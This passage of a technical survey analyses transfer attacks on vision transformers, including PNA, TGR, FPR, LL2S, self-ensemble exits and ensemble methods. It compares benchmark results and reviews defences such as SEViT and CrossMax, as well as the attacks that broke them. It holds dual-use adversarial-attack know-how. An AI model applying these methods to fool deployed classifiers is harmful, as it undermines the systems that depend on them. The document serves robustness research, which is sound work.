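where $V$ contains a vector for each token and $A$ contains the attention weights used to mix these vectors. Both depend on the image, so the gradient normally flows back through both. PNA treats $A$ as a constant and lets the gradient through $V$ only. In a trial with ViT-B/16 as the surrogate, doing this in all 12 blocks raised the average success rate on other models from 29.92% to 42.47%. PatchOut picks 130 of the 196 patches at random at each step, adds the perturbation only to those patches and updates only them.

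Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers with Token Gradient Regularization*, proposed token gradient regularisation (TGR), a less drastic change to the gradient. TGR sets the largest and smallest token gradients in each channel to zero and scales down the rest, on the idea that extreme gradients reflect features specific to the surrogate. With ViT-B/16 and momentum, TGR raised the average success rate from 49.9% to 69.8% on seven other transformers, and from 29.0% to 42.7% on four convolutional networks. Applying it to the attention weights alone gave about two-thirds of the gain, which fits the PNA result.

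Wang and colleagues describe three more attacks of this kind. Virtual dense connections (VDC) add shortcuts between blocks that exist only in the backward pass, so the surrogate's prediction stays the same but gradients from deep layers reach early blocks more directly. VDC is the most similar to the self-ensemble, which also gives early blocks a shorter path from the loss, but VDC adds no new predictions. Adaptive token tuning (ATT) rescales the gradient layer by layer to make it less variable, drops patches according to their content and weakens the gradient through attention. Self-attention patches restructure (SAPR) shuffles the tokens before each attention layer.

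Forward propagation refinement (FPR), by Ren and colleagues, alters what the surrogate computes on the way to its prediction. In a few chosen blocks, it multiplies each attention weight by a random number and applies a softmax to the result. It also blends every layer's output with the outputs from earlier steps of the attack:

$$\hat E_t = \eta\, \hat E_{t-1} + s\, E_t ,$$

where $E_t$ is the layer's output at step $t$. For ViT-B the settings were $\eta$ = 0.3 and $s$ = 0.8. Ren and colleagues also compared randomising the attention weights with PNA's approach, using the same five blocks for both. Blocking the attention gradient gave an average success rate of 60.6%, and randomising the weights gave 80.3%, so muting the gradient can't be the whole reason the random weights help.

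The strongest of these single-surrogate attacks is LL2S, introduced in *Harnessing the Computation Redundancy in ViTs to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). It is based on the observation that a vision transformer does more computation than it needs. At each block, LL2S can drop some attention weights, shuffle the attention heads (the parallel sets of weights within a layer), insert tokens from the clean image, or average several randomly thinned copies of the feed-forward layer. During the attack, it learns which of these changes raise the loss most at each block.

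LL2S also adds extra tokens, trained to make the surrogate harder to fool. In a test of this component alone, adding 400 tokens raised the average success rate from 54.09% to 69.76%. The surrogate then processes 597 tokens instead of 197, which at least triples the work of each pass. An attacker can train the tokens once in advance or separately for each image. LL2S may therefore need extra training, as RE does, while PNA, TGR and FPR need none.

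### A comparison without momentum

The test of the unrefined self-ensemble in *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers* also covered momentum and the paper's own attack. These are the average success rates when ViT-B/16 was the target:

| Attack | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Iterative FGSM | 20.77 |
| Iterative FGSM with the self-ensemble | 29.05 |
| Iterative FGSM with momentum | 41.23 |
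| Iterative FGSM with PNA and PatchOut | 46.10 |

The self-ensemble ran without momentum, but an attacker can use both, since momentum changes the optimiser and the extra exits change the loss. The 12-point gap between the two therefore doesn't mean that an attacker with momentum should ignore the exits. In the original experiments, adding the exits to momentum improved transfer from DeiT-B to ResNet152.

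The comparison with PNA and PatchOut is fairer, because that attack also ran without momentum. But its loss includes a term that rewards larger perturbations within the budget. With ViT-B/16 as the surrogate, this term alone raised the average success rate on transformers from 26.97% to 37.79%. The self-ensemble in this test didn't have the term, though an attacker could add it.

The self-ensemble's average also seems to cover fewer surrogates than the other attacks' averages. The test used 1,000 images, so each success rate is a multiple of 0.1%. With ViT-B/16 as the target, three surrogates remain (PiT-B, CaiT-S-24 and Visformer-S), and the average of their rates must end in 0, 3 or 7 when rounded to two decimals. Every other attack's average for this target does, but the self-ensemble's is 29.05%, which could be the average of two rates but not three. The same is true of its 21.25% with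 PiT-B as the target. The most likely explanation is that the experiment left out Visformer-S as a surrogate for the self-ensemble, since Visformer-S has no class token to build exits from. Leaving out CaiT-S-24 would also fit the numbers.

Zhang and colleagues list results for each surrogate separately, which shows how much leaving one out could change the average. With momentum, perturbations from PiT-B fooled ViT-B/16 on 24.7% of images, those from CaiT-S-24 on 70.9% and those from Visformer-S on 28.1%. The average, 41.23%, matches the figure in the earlier paper. It would rise to 47.8% without Visformer-S and fall to 26.4% without CaiT-S-24. Some or even most of the self-ensemble's 8.28-point lead over iterative FGSM could therefore come from the missing surrogate.

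The test is reasonable evidence that the unrefined self-ensemble is hard to apply to many vision transformers, but poor evidence of how strong the method is with a suitable surrogate and the optimiser an attacker would choose.

Zhang and colleagues left the self-ensemble out of their tests because refinement takes time and some transformers have few class tokens. The first objection doesn't apply to the unrefined exits.

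Several later papers also leave the self-ensemble out of their comparisons, including those on FPR and LL2S. Another is *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Commonality-Oriented Gradient Optimization* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), whose attack suppresses gradients that seem specific to the surrogate and strengthens the image's lower frequencies. It beat ATT by an average of 10.1 points on transformers at ε = 8. Attacks have therefore improved since ATT, but this result doesn't directly show how the self-ensemble compares.

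### The 2026 benchmark

Wang and colleagues did include RE. Their published averages cover 13 targets, including the standard ViT, which is the surrogate for most of the other attacks but not for RE. Leaving that target out gives a fairer average. The last three columns split the remaining 12 targets into undefended convolutional networks, undefended transformers, and models with a defence such as adversarial training or a filter that removes the perturbation. All figures are success rates in per cent.

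| Attack | All 13 targets | Without ViT | 4 convolutional | 3 transformers | 5 defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LL2S | 75.6 | 73.6 | 84.3 | 85.8 | 57.7 |
| ATT | 63.9 | 60.9 | 70.1 | 75.0 | 45.0 |
| FPR | 62.1 | 59.0 | 73.1 | 64.2 | 44.5 |
| TGR | 61.7 | 58.6 | 68.9 | 68.5 | 44.3 |
| VDC | 59.3 | 55.9 | 63.9 | 68.7 | 41.8 |
| SAPR | 56.4 | 52.8 | 63.0 | 62.8 | 38.5 |
| RE | 54.6 | 53.6 | 69.2 | 53.1 | 41.4 |
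| PNA with PatchOut | 53.6 | 50.1 | 58.3 | 59.6 | 37.9 |

Without the ViT column, RE moves ahead of SAPR, but only by 0.8 points, which is too little to mean much with 1,000 images. Leaving out the defended models as well puts SAPR ahead again, by 62.9% to 62.3%. RE still trails TGR by 5 points, ATT by 7 and LL2S by 20.

RE falls behind mainly on transformers. On the three transformers, it trails TGR by 15 points and ATT by 22, and even PNA with PatchOut does better. On the convolutional networks, it matches TGR and is only a point behind ATT. We would expect this pattern if refinement worked partly by adding convolutions to the surrogate.

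The choice of surrogate could also produce this pattern. The benchmark's surrogate for RE is presumably one of the DeiTs that Naseer and colleagues refined. Results from Ren and colleagues show how the size of a surrogate can shift an attack's strengths. They ran TGR on both ViT-B and PiT-T, a much smaller transformer. The table sets their success rates beside RE's in the benchmark:

| Target | TGR from ViT-B | TGR from PiT-T | RE in the benchmark |
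|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 82.7 |
| PiT | 63.8 | 46.9 | 41.5 |
| Visformer | 69.9 | 54.1 | 51.1 |
| Swin | 81.1 | 62.5 | 66.6 |

RE's results look much more like TGR's results with the small surrogate, PiT-T, than those with ViT-B. If the benchmark used a refined DeiT-T, the surrogate's size might explain much of RE's weakness on transformers. This is only a guess, because PiT-T differs from ViT-B in more than size.

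Attack success can vary greatly even between surrogates of the same size. DeiT-B and ViT-B have nearly the same architecture but were trained differently. In Ren and colleagues' tests on the same 12 targets, the plain momentum attack had an average success rate of 71.0% from DeiT-B and 50.9% from ViT-B. That 20-point difference is as large as the gap by which RE trails LL2S in the benchmark.

To isolate RE's contribution, we would need results for the plain attack on the benchmark's RE surrogate. The benchmark doesn't include these, or even results for plain momentum on its standard ViT. Liu and colleagues provide a rough substitute for the standard ViT results. They tested eight undefended networks that appear to be the same as the benchmark's, since the LL2S success rates they report are within two points of the benchmark's on all eight.

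In their tests, a plain momentum attack from ViT-B/16 averaged 49.5% on the four convolutional networks and 45.8% on the three transformers. RE's averages in the benchmark are 20 and 7 points higher. So RE still does clearly better than an ordinary attack from an ordinary ViT, although the change of surrogate could account for some of the difference.

### How stable is the ranking?

The ranking of the rival attacks changes from paper to paper, even when the papers use the same surrogate. With ViT-B as the surrogate, Ren and colleagues report an average of 84.3% for FPR and 76.9% for TGR. FPR leads by only 0.4 points in the benchmark, and TGR leads 68.4% to 65.6% in Liu and colleagues' tests.

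The results for individual targets suggest that FPR is less reproducible than TGR. On PiT, Visformer and Swin, TGR's success rates in the benchmark are at most 6 points below those Ren and colleagues report, while FPR's are 11 to 18 points below. Ren and colleagues tuned FPR separately for each surrogate and left the other attacks at their default settings, which may have favoured FPR in their comparison. Different settings could also easily change a gap of a few points between RE and one of these attacks. LL2S has a much larger lead, which appears both in the benchmark and in its developers' own tests.

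Another way to compare the attacks is to measure how much each one adds to plain momentum with DeiT-B as the surrogate. Naseer and colleagues did this for RE, and Ren and colleagues did it for TGR and FPR. The two papers used different images and mostly different target models, so the figures below pair ResNet152 with ResNeXt-50, a related convolutional network, and T2T-ViT-24 with PiT-B. Each figure is the attack's success rate on the images where plain momentum failed to fool the target.

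| Attack from DeiT-B | Convolutional target | Transformer target |
|---|---|---|
| RE | 46% (ResNet152) | 33% (T2T-ViT-24) |
| TGR | 39% (ResNeXt-50) | 43% (PiT-B) |
| FPR | 52% (ResNeXt-50) | 51% (PiT-B) |

RE falls between TGR and FPR on the convolutional target and behind both on the transformer. This comparison slightly favors RE, because TGR reaches 52% and FPR 64% across all six of Ren and colleagues' convolutional targets. Still, the pattern is similar to the benchmark's, even though the surrogate here had the same architecture and size in every case. A small surrogate is therefore less likely to be the only reason RE does worse on transformers in the benchmark.

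The unrefined exits alone give only 17% on ResNet152, so RE is competitive with TGR mainly because of refinement, which requires extra training that TGR does not require.

### Other ways to use the intermediate blocks

An attacker can also use a transformer's intermediate blocks without classification heads or class scores. *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes such an attack, called dSVA. It trains a generator, a network that produces the perturbation in a single pass, to change the features in the penultimate block of two vision transformers, DINO and MAE, which learned from images without labels.

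Like refinement, dSVA requires one pass through the ImageNet training set. In the benchmark it averages 58.5% against RE's 54.6%, with each attack's own surrogate excluded from its average. The difference again depends on the type of target. dSVA averages 84.5% on the four undefended convolutional networks, 15 points above RE, but scores lower than RE on three of the four undefended transformers.

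Wu and colleagues found a similar split when they compared dSVA with ATT at ε = 10. dSVA fooled ResNet-50 on 81.70% of images, against 40.85% for ATT, but on PiT-B dSVA scored 50.48% and ATT 51.12%. A late intermediate block can therefore be very useful for fooling convolutional networks even when the attack ignores class predictions. We can't tell from this whether attacking features generally works better than attacking exits, because dSVA also replaces the optimiser with a trained generator and uses two surrogates.

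### Ensembles of one model and of several

Wang and colleagues remark that self-ensembles such as Ghost Networks tend to do worse than other ensemble attacks, largely because their members are not diverse enough. Ghost Networks creates many variants of one network by randomly switching off some of its units and perturbing its skip connections. The remark may not apply to the exits of a vision transformer, since the benchmark lists RE in a different category, and the evidence about Ghost Networks is also doubtful.

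According to the caption of the results, every ensemble attack used four surrogates: ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3. Averaging these four fooled each of them on at least 99.4% of images. Ghost Networks fooled ResNet-50 on 99.3%, but the other three on 77.4%, 70.6% and 51.6%. The three lower figures look like transfer results from an attack that used ResNet-50 alone. If so, the results compare variants of one network with an ensemble of four different networks, and the number of surrogates could explain the gap.

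The better baseline is plain momentum on ResNet-50, which averages 38.3%, compared with 43.9% for Ghost Networks. The real gain may be larger, because the Ghost Networks figure for Swin looks like an error. It is 9.9%, far below plain momentum's 28.1%, although Ghost Networks does better than momentum on the other three transformers. Excluding Swin and ResNet-50 itself, Ghost Networks averages 41.9% and plain momentum averages 33.6%.

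So variants of one network help, at least in this case. More diverse members might help more, but these results can't separate the effect of diversity from the effect of the number of networks. The best ensemble attack in the benchmark, which averages 74.1%, samples its members from fine-tuned versions of the surrogate, so members with a common origin don't necessarily make a weak ensemble.

ViT-EnsembleAttack, by Cao and colleagues, combines separate vision transformers and is therefore not a direct rival to attacks that have only one. It uses ViT-B/16, PiT-B, Visformer-S and a version of DeiT-B, and makes three altered copies of each:

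- One copy drops attention heads at random.
- Another rescales the attention scores by random factors.
- The third mixes the outputs of the feed-forward layers.

An automatic search sets the strength of each alteration by testing how well the resulting perturbations fool the other three models. The attack then combines the losses of all 12 copies.

Averaged over four optimisers, ViT-EnsembleAttack reached success rates of 98.4% on eight transformers and 88.3% on eight convolutional or partly convolutional networks. A plain average of the four original models reached 70.5% and 48.1% on the same two groups. ViT-EnsembleAttack needs six times as much computation as the plain ensemble, plus a one-time search of about 40 minutes. Cao and colleagues describe it as the first ensemble attack designed for vision transformers, to the best of their knowledge, but the earlier self-ensemble attack also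 qualifies if the exits of a single transformer count as an ensemble.

Some of the gain comes from a larger step size rather than from the altered copies. Cao and colleagues also tripled the step, from 1.6 to 4.8 gray levels, so a colour value can reach the limit of 16 in four steps instead of ten. This change alone raised the plain ensemble to 87.1% on transformers and 65.5% on convolutional networks, and it might also help a self-ensemble.

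### Could an attacker combine them?

An attacker could combine the self-ensemble with PNA, because the self-ensemble changes which predictions the attack uses, while PNA changes how gradients pass through the blocks. The class token collects information from the patches through $V$, and PNA still lets gradients flow through $V$, so the gradient from every prediction would still reach the pixels. PatchOut should also be compatible, because it changes only which patches carry the perturbation.

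TGR might remove much of the gradient that the extra exits add. Without refinement, each exit adds its gradient at the class token of its own block. This would tend to make the class token's gradient unusually large, and TGR sets the largest gradients to zero. Some of the added gradient could still pass through the skip connections, but it isn't obvious that the two methods together would beat TGR alone.

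When the rival attacks are combined with other attacks, their gains don't simply add up. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with ViT-B/16, adding PatchOut to TGR raised the average from 73.6% to 76.0% on transformers and from 42.7% to 46.7% on convolutional networks. Ren and colleagues added FPR to variance tuning, which steadies the gradient by sampling it at nearby images, and the average on six convolutional networks rose from 57.3% to 81.7%. But FPR with ordinary momentum reached 83.8% on the same networks, so variance tuning added nothing.

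Testing the self-ensemble combined with PNA would therefore require four attacks on the same surrogate: momentum alone, momentum with the self-ensemble, momentum with PNA, and all three together. ViT-B/16 would be a suitable surrogate because it has a class token at every block.

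## Why would attacking several blocks transfer better?

Attacking the unrefined exits makes DeiT-B a better surrogate without changing the model, so the improvement must come from a difference in the perturbation. The exits may act as an ensemble, making the perturbation less dependent on the quirks of any one classifier. The attack may damage early features that other models also rely on. Or the early exits may help simply by giving the gradient a shorter path back to the pixels. More than one of these explanations could be true. They are better tested on the unrefined exits, because refinement also changes the surrogate, which could itself explain better transfer.

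### Do the exits act as an ensemble?

Attacking several models at once usually transfers better than attacking one. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, offer a theory of why. They treat the surrogates and the target as draws from one distribution of trained classifiers, and score an adversarial image by its expected loss over that distribution. The transferability error is how far this score falls short of the best one possible within the budget. For labels of 1 and −1 and squared loss, the expected loss splits into two parts:

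$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-y)^2\big] = \big(\bar f(x)-y\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}\big(f(x)\big),$$

where $\bar f(x)$ is the models' mean output. Yao and colleagues call the loss of the mean "vulnerability" and the variance "diversity", and advise attackers to pick surrogates that are both strong and diverse.

Suppose the true label is 1 and three models each output −0.5 for an altered image. A negative output counts as the label −1, so the image fools all three. The variance of the outputs is zero, so the expected loss equals the loss of the mean, (−0.5 − 1)² = 2.25. Another image produces outputs of 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. The mean is the same, but the variance of 0.67 raises the expected loss to 2.92. By this measure the second image transfers better, although it fools only two of the three models. This happens because moving an output from −0.5 to −1.5 adds 4 to the squared loss, while moving one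 from −0.5 to 0.5 subtracts only 2.

The identity therefore concerns loss, not fooling rates. It also holds for any image and any set of models, so it can't show by itself that more varied surrogates lead an attacker to a better image. Yao and colleagues address that question by deriving an upper bound on the transferability error, which tightens as the number of surrogates grows and loosens as they become more dependent on one another. The exits of a DeiT raise the number of surrogates from 1 to 12, but they are highly dependent because they share most of their blocks.

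The bound doesn't cover this case. The theorem assumes that anything with zero probability for independently drawn surrogates also has zero probability for the real ones. Exits 8 and 9 always match exactly in eight blocks, which has zero probability for two networks with independently drawn, continuously distributed weights. The exits also don't resemble the likely targets, since exit 3 gets almost every image wrong. Yao and colleagues discuss an extension to targets from a different distribution, but it wouldn't remove the problem of shared weights.

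In their experiments, diversity played a small role even among separate networks. They trained 54 small networks with varied architectures, data transformations and regularisation, and used them as surrogates to attack a ResNet-18 on three datasets of small images. The variance was about a tenth the size of the loss. Adding surrogates, up to 18, raised the success rate throughout, including on CIFAR-10, where the variance sometimes fell and was about a hundredth the size of the vulnerability term. The extra models therefore helped mostly through the loss of the mean.

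This definition of diversity would also overstate the useful diversity among a DeiT's exits. On a clean image, the last exit usually gives the correct class a high score and the first six don't, so the exits' outputs vary a great deal before any attack begins. That variance comes from the early exits being poor classifiers, and it needn't make them useful in an ensemble.

A more direct test is whether exits can stand in for separate models. Naseer and colleagues attacked DeiT-B alone and all three DeiTs together, each with and without the unrefined earlier exits. The fooling rates on ResNet152, in per cent, were:

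| Optimiser | DeiT-B, last exit | DeiT-B, all exits | Three DeiTs, last exits | Three DeiTs, all exits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 25.56 | 32.84 | 46.1 | 49.4 |
| MIM | 44.66 | 54.30 | 62.6 | 67.3 |
| DIM | 59.14 | 78.36 | 77.2 | 77.8 |

The earlier exits add much less when the attack already uses three models. With DIM, their contribution drops from 19.2 points to 0.6. We would expect this if exits and extra models improved transfer in the same way, but the two smaller DeiTs also gain less from their exits, which would lower the benefit for the three models together.

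With PGD and MIM, adding two more models helps considerably more than adding 11 more exits, but with DIM, DeiT-B's exits beat the three separate models on ResNet152 and on the six other targets in the comparison. If variety among the members were the whole explanation, classifiers that share most of their weights shouldn't beat three separately trained networks. The smaller DeiTs don't seem to weaken the three-model ensemble against ResNet152 either, since with DIM each of them transfers to that target better than plain DeiT-B does.

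The number of exits also can't explain why larger surrogates gain more from them with PGD, because every DeiT has the same number. DeiT-B's exits might disagree with one another in more useful ways, but nobody seems to have measured this.

When a network has several exits, correlation between them can let an attack on one exit fool others. *NEO-KD* (2023) describes a defense that trains the exits to respond differently to adversarial images. *Dynamic Neural Network is All You Need* (2023) finds that the dependence between exits grows with the number of exits. If an attack on a DeiT's last exit already fooled the earlier ones, adding the earlier exits to the loss would help the attacker little.

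### Does the attack damage features that models share?

Naseer and colleagues measured the fooling rate at each block of the surrogate. Plain MIM failed to fool the exits of the initial blocks, while the self-ensemble attack was about as effective at the intermediate exits as at the last one. If early features, such as edges and textures, are more alike across models than late ones, disrupting them could do more harm to an unseen target.

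This evidence is weaker than it looks. The self-ensemble attack maximises the loss at every exit, so its success at fooling those exits mainly confirms that the optimiser works. The first six exits also classify almost no clean images correctly. An attack can change one wrong prediction to another without damaging any useful feature, or damage features without changing the prediction. For instance, an exit that gave nearly every image the same label would look very robust even if the attack damaged its features.

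Classifiers trained on intermediate tokens avoid that problem, and two groups have built defences from them. In *Self-Ensembling Vision Transformer (SEViT) for Robust Medical Image Classification*, Almalik, Yaqub and Nandakumar (2022) observed that an attack on a ViT-B/16 moves the tokens further from their clean values in late blocks than in early ones. So they trained a separate four-layer classifier on the patch tokens after each block, because they found the intermediate class tokens too uninformative. SEViT takes a majority vote among the first five of these classifiers and the model's own head, so the early classifiers can outvote the head.

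On retinal photographs, which the model had to label as healthy or diseased, PGD with a budget of about 8 reduced the plain model's accuracy from 97.64% to zero. SEViT still classified 77.64% of the attacked images correctly, although its accuracy on clean images was only 85.62%. *SEDA*, a follow-up study (Imam, Almakky and colleagues, 2023), reports results for chest X-rays with about the same budget. Under PGD, the plain model was 32.62% accurate, and a version of SEViT with three early classifiers was 82.75% accurate.

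So early patch tokens keep enough information to classify these images after an attack on the last class token. But the attacker in both studies computed the perturbation on the plain model without knowing about the extra classifiers. Almalik and colleagues left testing against a fully informed attacker to future work.

A control experiment by Imam and colleagues suggests that early layers may not be the reason for the high scores. They trained a small convolutional network to imitate the plain ViT without using any of its intermediate tokens. The network reached 86.67% under PGD, higher than SEViT, apparently on the same attacked images. On this task, a perturbation made for one classifier may transfer poorly to another, whether the second classifier uses early tokens or works directly from the image.

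In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) fine-tuned a ResNet152 on CIFAR-10 and trained a linear probe on each layer. When they attacked the final classifier with a budget of 8, the probes' accuracy fell sharply only in the last few layers. The probability of the attacker's chosen class also rose only there, so probes on the middle layers could still identify the original class of an image that the network mislabelled.

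They then attacked the probes at several depths, one at a time. Each attack reduced the targeted probe's accuracy to zero but otherwise affected mostly nearby layers. Attacks on early layers didn't transfer to middle or late ones, attacks on middle layers didn't transfer to early or late ones, and attacks on late layers had little effect on the rest.

This supports half of the early-damage explanation, because it shows that an ordinary attack can leave early features usable. But it counts against the other half, because if fooling an early layer doesn't disturb the late layers of the same network, it is hard to see why it would disturb the final prediction of a different one. Attacking all depths at once might still have an effect that attacking any single depth does not. A DeiT may also behave differently from a ResNet, particularly because each of its blocks adds to the class token, and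 Naseer and colleagues used twice the budget.

#### What happened when attackers targeted every layer

Fort and Lakshminarayanan turned the partial overlap between layers into a defence. It gives the network noisy copies of the image at four resolutions and combines the probes' predictions by a rule they call CrossMax:

1. Subtract each probe's highest class score from all its scores, so that no overconfident probe can dominate.
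2. For each class, subtract the highest remaining score that any probe gives it.
3. Take the third-highest result for each class, and predict the class with the highest value.

An attacker therefore has to raise the score of a wrong class at several layers. Under Auto-Attack with a budget of 8, the network with multi-resolution input alone kept 41.44% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 25.00% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 categories. Also combining the layers increased accuracy to 53.12% and 46.29%. Ensembles of three such models reached 71.88% and 48.16%.

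Accuracy fell below these figures under an attack designed for the defence. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the model with the published code and found that both CrossMax and the random changes to the input hid useful gradients from the attacker. The table shows how accuracy fell as they improved the attack on 100 test images. Each row includes the changes to the attack from the rows above it.

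| Attack | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| Auto-Attack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| Optimising against the mean of the layers' logits | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| Averaging gradients over the random changes | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| More steps, more averaging and another loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |

(An earlier version of the study reported even lower accuracy, but a bug had allowed perturbations larger than the budget.)

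The change in the fourth row amounts to a self-ensemble attack. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues replaced CrossMax with a plain average of the intermediate classifiers' logits, optimised the image against that average, and then tested the image on the real defence. This step alone lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 21 points. Evidently, a single perturbation within the usual budget can fool enough layers to change their combined prediction. The early layers in the previous experiments may have looked robust mainly because the attacks weren't aimed at them.

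None of this directly tests transfer to another architecture, because the attack and the defence used the same network. *Dynamic Neural Network is All You Need* comes closer. It tests an attack that changes the predictions of early exits while keeping the final prediction correct, and finds that the attack transfers poorly between multi-exit networks. On the target network, the images could either keep the final label or change the early predictions, but rarely did both. This doesn't necessarily mean that the networks don't share early weaknesses, and the failure might not matter to an attacker who wants the final label to change, as here.

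### Do early exits give the gradient a shorter path?

The gradient from exit 3 passes back through only three blocks, while the gradient from exit 12 passes through all of them. Work on convolutional networks had already shown that the gradient's path affects transfer. *Skip Connections Matter* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) attacked a ResNet-18, in which each residual module adds its output to its input through a skip connection. Making the gradient bypass the last two modules raised the attack's success rate on VGG19 from 52.52% to 62.10%, although the prediction under attack was the same.

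Bypassing every module would discard too much information about the image, so their skip gradient method (SGM) only weakens the gradient through each one. If a module computes $z_{i+1} = z_i + f_{i+1}(z_i)$, the ordinary gradient contains a factor $1 + \partial f_{i+1}/\partial z_i$, and SGM changes it to

$$1 + \gamma\,\frac{\partial f_{i+1}}{\partial z_i}, \qquad 0 < \gamma \le 1.$$

With PGD and $\gamma$ = 0.5, success on Inception-v3 rose from 23.23% to 28.92% for ResNet-18, from 26.56% to 44.84% for ResNet-152, and from 36.01% to 65.48% for DenseNet-201, which has far more skip connections. Wu, Wang and colleagues believe that skip connections expose low-level information that transfers better between networks. If so, the shorter path would help by attacking shared early features, so this explanation overlaps with the previous one.

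The connection with the self-ensemble becomes clearer when we write out both gradients for a DeiT. Let $z_k$ be the tokens after block $k$, $J_k$ the derivative of what block $k$ adds to them, and $g_k$ the gradient of exit $k$'s loss with respect to $z_k$. The plain attack uses

$$g_{12}(I+J_{12})(I+J_{11})\cdots(I+J_1)\,\frac{\partial z_0}{\partial x},$$

and the self-ensemble uses

$$\sum_{k=1}^{12} g_k\,(I+J_k)\cdots(I+J_1)\,\frac{\partial z_0}{\partial x}.$$

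Multiplying out the brackets gives one term for each route back through the network. At each block, the gradient either takes the skip connection ($I$) or goes through the block's layers ($J_k$). The plain attack already includes short routes, each once. In the self-ensemble, a route whose deepest block is block 3 appears in the gradients of exits 3 to 12, so it counts ten times, while a route through block 12 counts once. If all the $g_k$ were equal, the self-ensemble would be the plain attack with more weight on shallow routes.

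SGM discounts long routes, whereas the self-ensemble mostly discounts routes through late blocks. SGM multiplies a route's weight by $\gamma$ for every module on it, wherever the module is. With $\gamma$ = 0.6, a route through five modules has 13% of the weight of a route through one. If the five modules were in the first five blocks, the self-ensemble would give that route two-thirds of the weight of a route through block 1 alone. In a DeiT, the route that uses only skip connections contributes nothing under either method, because it ends at the initial class token, which is the same for every image.

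The actual $g_k$ differ because each exit makes its own prediction. These differences are the only thing the exits add besides the shorter routes, and an experiment could remove them.

#### Skip gradients in a vision transformer

Wang, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"*, applied SGM to transformers by weakening the gradient through both the attention layer and the feed-forward layer of each block. With PGD and $\gamma$ = 0.6, the success rate of attacks transferred from ViT-B to VGG-16 rose from 16.34% to 21.04%, compared with a rise from 45.00% to 58.68% when ResNet-50 was the surrogate.

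Some of their figures are unreliable. In one row, a feature-based attack on ViT-B gains 13.6 points on VGG-16 from SGM, but all ten success rates in that row are identical to those of a different attack two rows below. Someone probably copied the wrong row. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, PGD with SGM reaches 99.98% on ResNet-152, far out of line with its other results. The PGD results for ViT-B show no such problem.

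They also tested virtual dense connections (VDC), whose backward shortcuts come close to a self-ensemble without the extra predictions. The table compares these results with Naseer and colleagues' PGD results for the unrefined exits. Both studies used 5,000 images, 10 steps and ε = 16. All figures are percentages.

| Target | ViT-B, plain | ViT-B, SGM | ViT-B, VDC | DeiT-B, plain | DeiT-B, E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
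| ResNet152 | 8.02 | 10.25 | 10.06 | 25.56 | 32.84 |
| DenseNet201 | 10.04 | 13.33 | 12.83 | 30.24 | 38.66 |
| TNT | 25.99 | 32.57 | 31.93 | 52.76 | 64.20 |

All three methods multiply the plain attack's rate by between 1.2 and 1.35. By that measure, shorter paths could account for the whole effect of the unrefined exits. In percentage points, however, SGM and VDC gain only about 30% to 60% as much as E. We can't tell which comparison is fairer because the surrogates start from such different rates. VDC may also have used a different optimiser from the plain attack. Still, the results make the gradient-path explanation plausible for vision transformers.

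Wang, Mo and colleagues analyze a very simple case, a classifier with two inputs and one residual block. They prove that, under certain conditions on the block's derivatives, some value of $\gamma$ below 1 aligns the attack better with the direction that leads away from the training data. A perturbation in that direction should work against many models, since they learned from similar data. The proof doesn't cover a 12-block transformer.

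The surrogate's size is a problem for this explanation too. The exits shorten the gradient's path by the same number of blocks in all three DeiTs, yet the larger models gain more from them. Shorter paths may be necessary for the gain, but the features at the exits must matter too.

### Telling the explanations apart

The experiments below would all use DeiT-B, the same optimiser and the same images. Removing exits comes first because it requires no new training. Each entry gives the result expected if the corresponding explanation accounted for most of the gain over the plain attack.

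| Experiment | Ensemble | Early damage | Shorter path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove exits 1 to 6 | Gain mostly stays | Gain mostly disappears | Gain shrinks |
| Take each exit from a separately trained DeiT-B | Gain grows | Little change | Little change |
| Use only the last exit's loss, but send its gradient directly into every block | Gain disappears | Gain stays only if early features still suffer | Gain stays |

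To find which exits matter most, one could remove them in groups, or start with exit 12 and add earlier exits one at a time. Removing only one exit could understate its importance because neighbouring exits overlap heavily. Removing exit 8, for example, might have little effect on transfer while exits 7 and 9 remain.

The separate copies in the second row would keep the depths and path lengths the same while removing the shared weights. Training 12 networks would take a lot of compute, but four copies with three exits each would already reduce the dependence. Attacking the last exits of the same copies as well would show how much of any improvement comes from having more models.

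*Triple Wins* (2020), a study of networks with several outputs, or exits, defines three attacks that could test whether the exits need to work together. A single attack targets one exit. An average attack maximises the mean loss over all exits, as the self-ensemble does. A max-average attack makes one image per exit and keeps the image with the highest mean loss across all exits. If the single attack on exit 9 transferred as well as the average attack, that would count against the ensemble explanation. If the max-average attack matched the average attack, the attacker would need several exits to choose the image but not to compute its gradient.

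Any of these tests could mislead if the early exits barely influence the perturbation. Removing exits 1 to 6 might then change nothing even if early features were important. To rule this out, the researcher could compute each exit's pixel gradient separately, scale all 12 to the same size and add them. Repeating the removal tests with these scaled gradients would show whether an exit is unhelpful or just had too small a gradient to matter. This would take up to 12 backward passes per step instead of one.

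It would also help to compare each exit's gradient with the target's. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* defines gradient similarity as the cosine similarity between the two models' loss gradients, and measures smoothness by the largest curvature of the loss around the image. If adding exits raised the cosine similarity, the self-ensemble would be finding a direction that the models share. If adding exits only made the loss smoother, the gain might come from steadier steps that use more of the perturbation budget. The same study suggests that ViTs' default training may limit how well attacks made on them transfer, so these measurements would be worth repeating on DeiTs trained in different ways.

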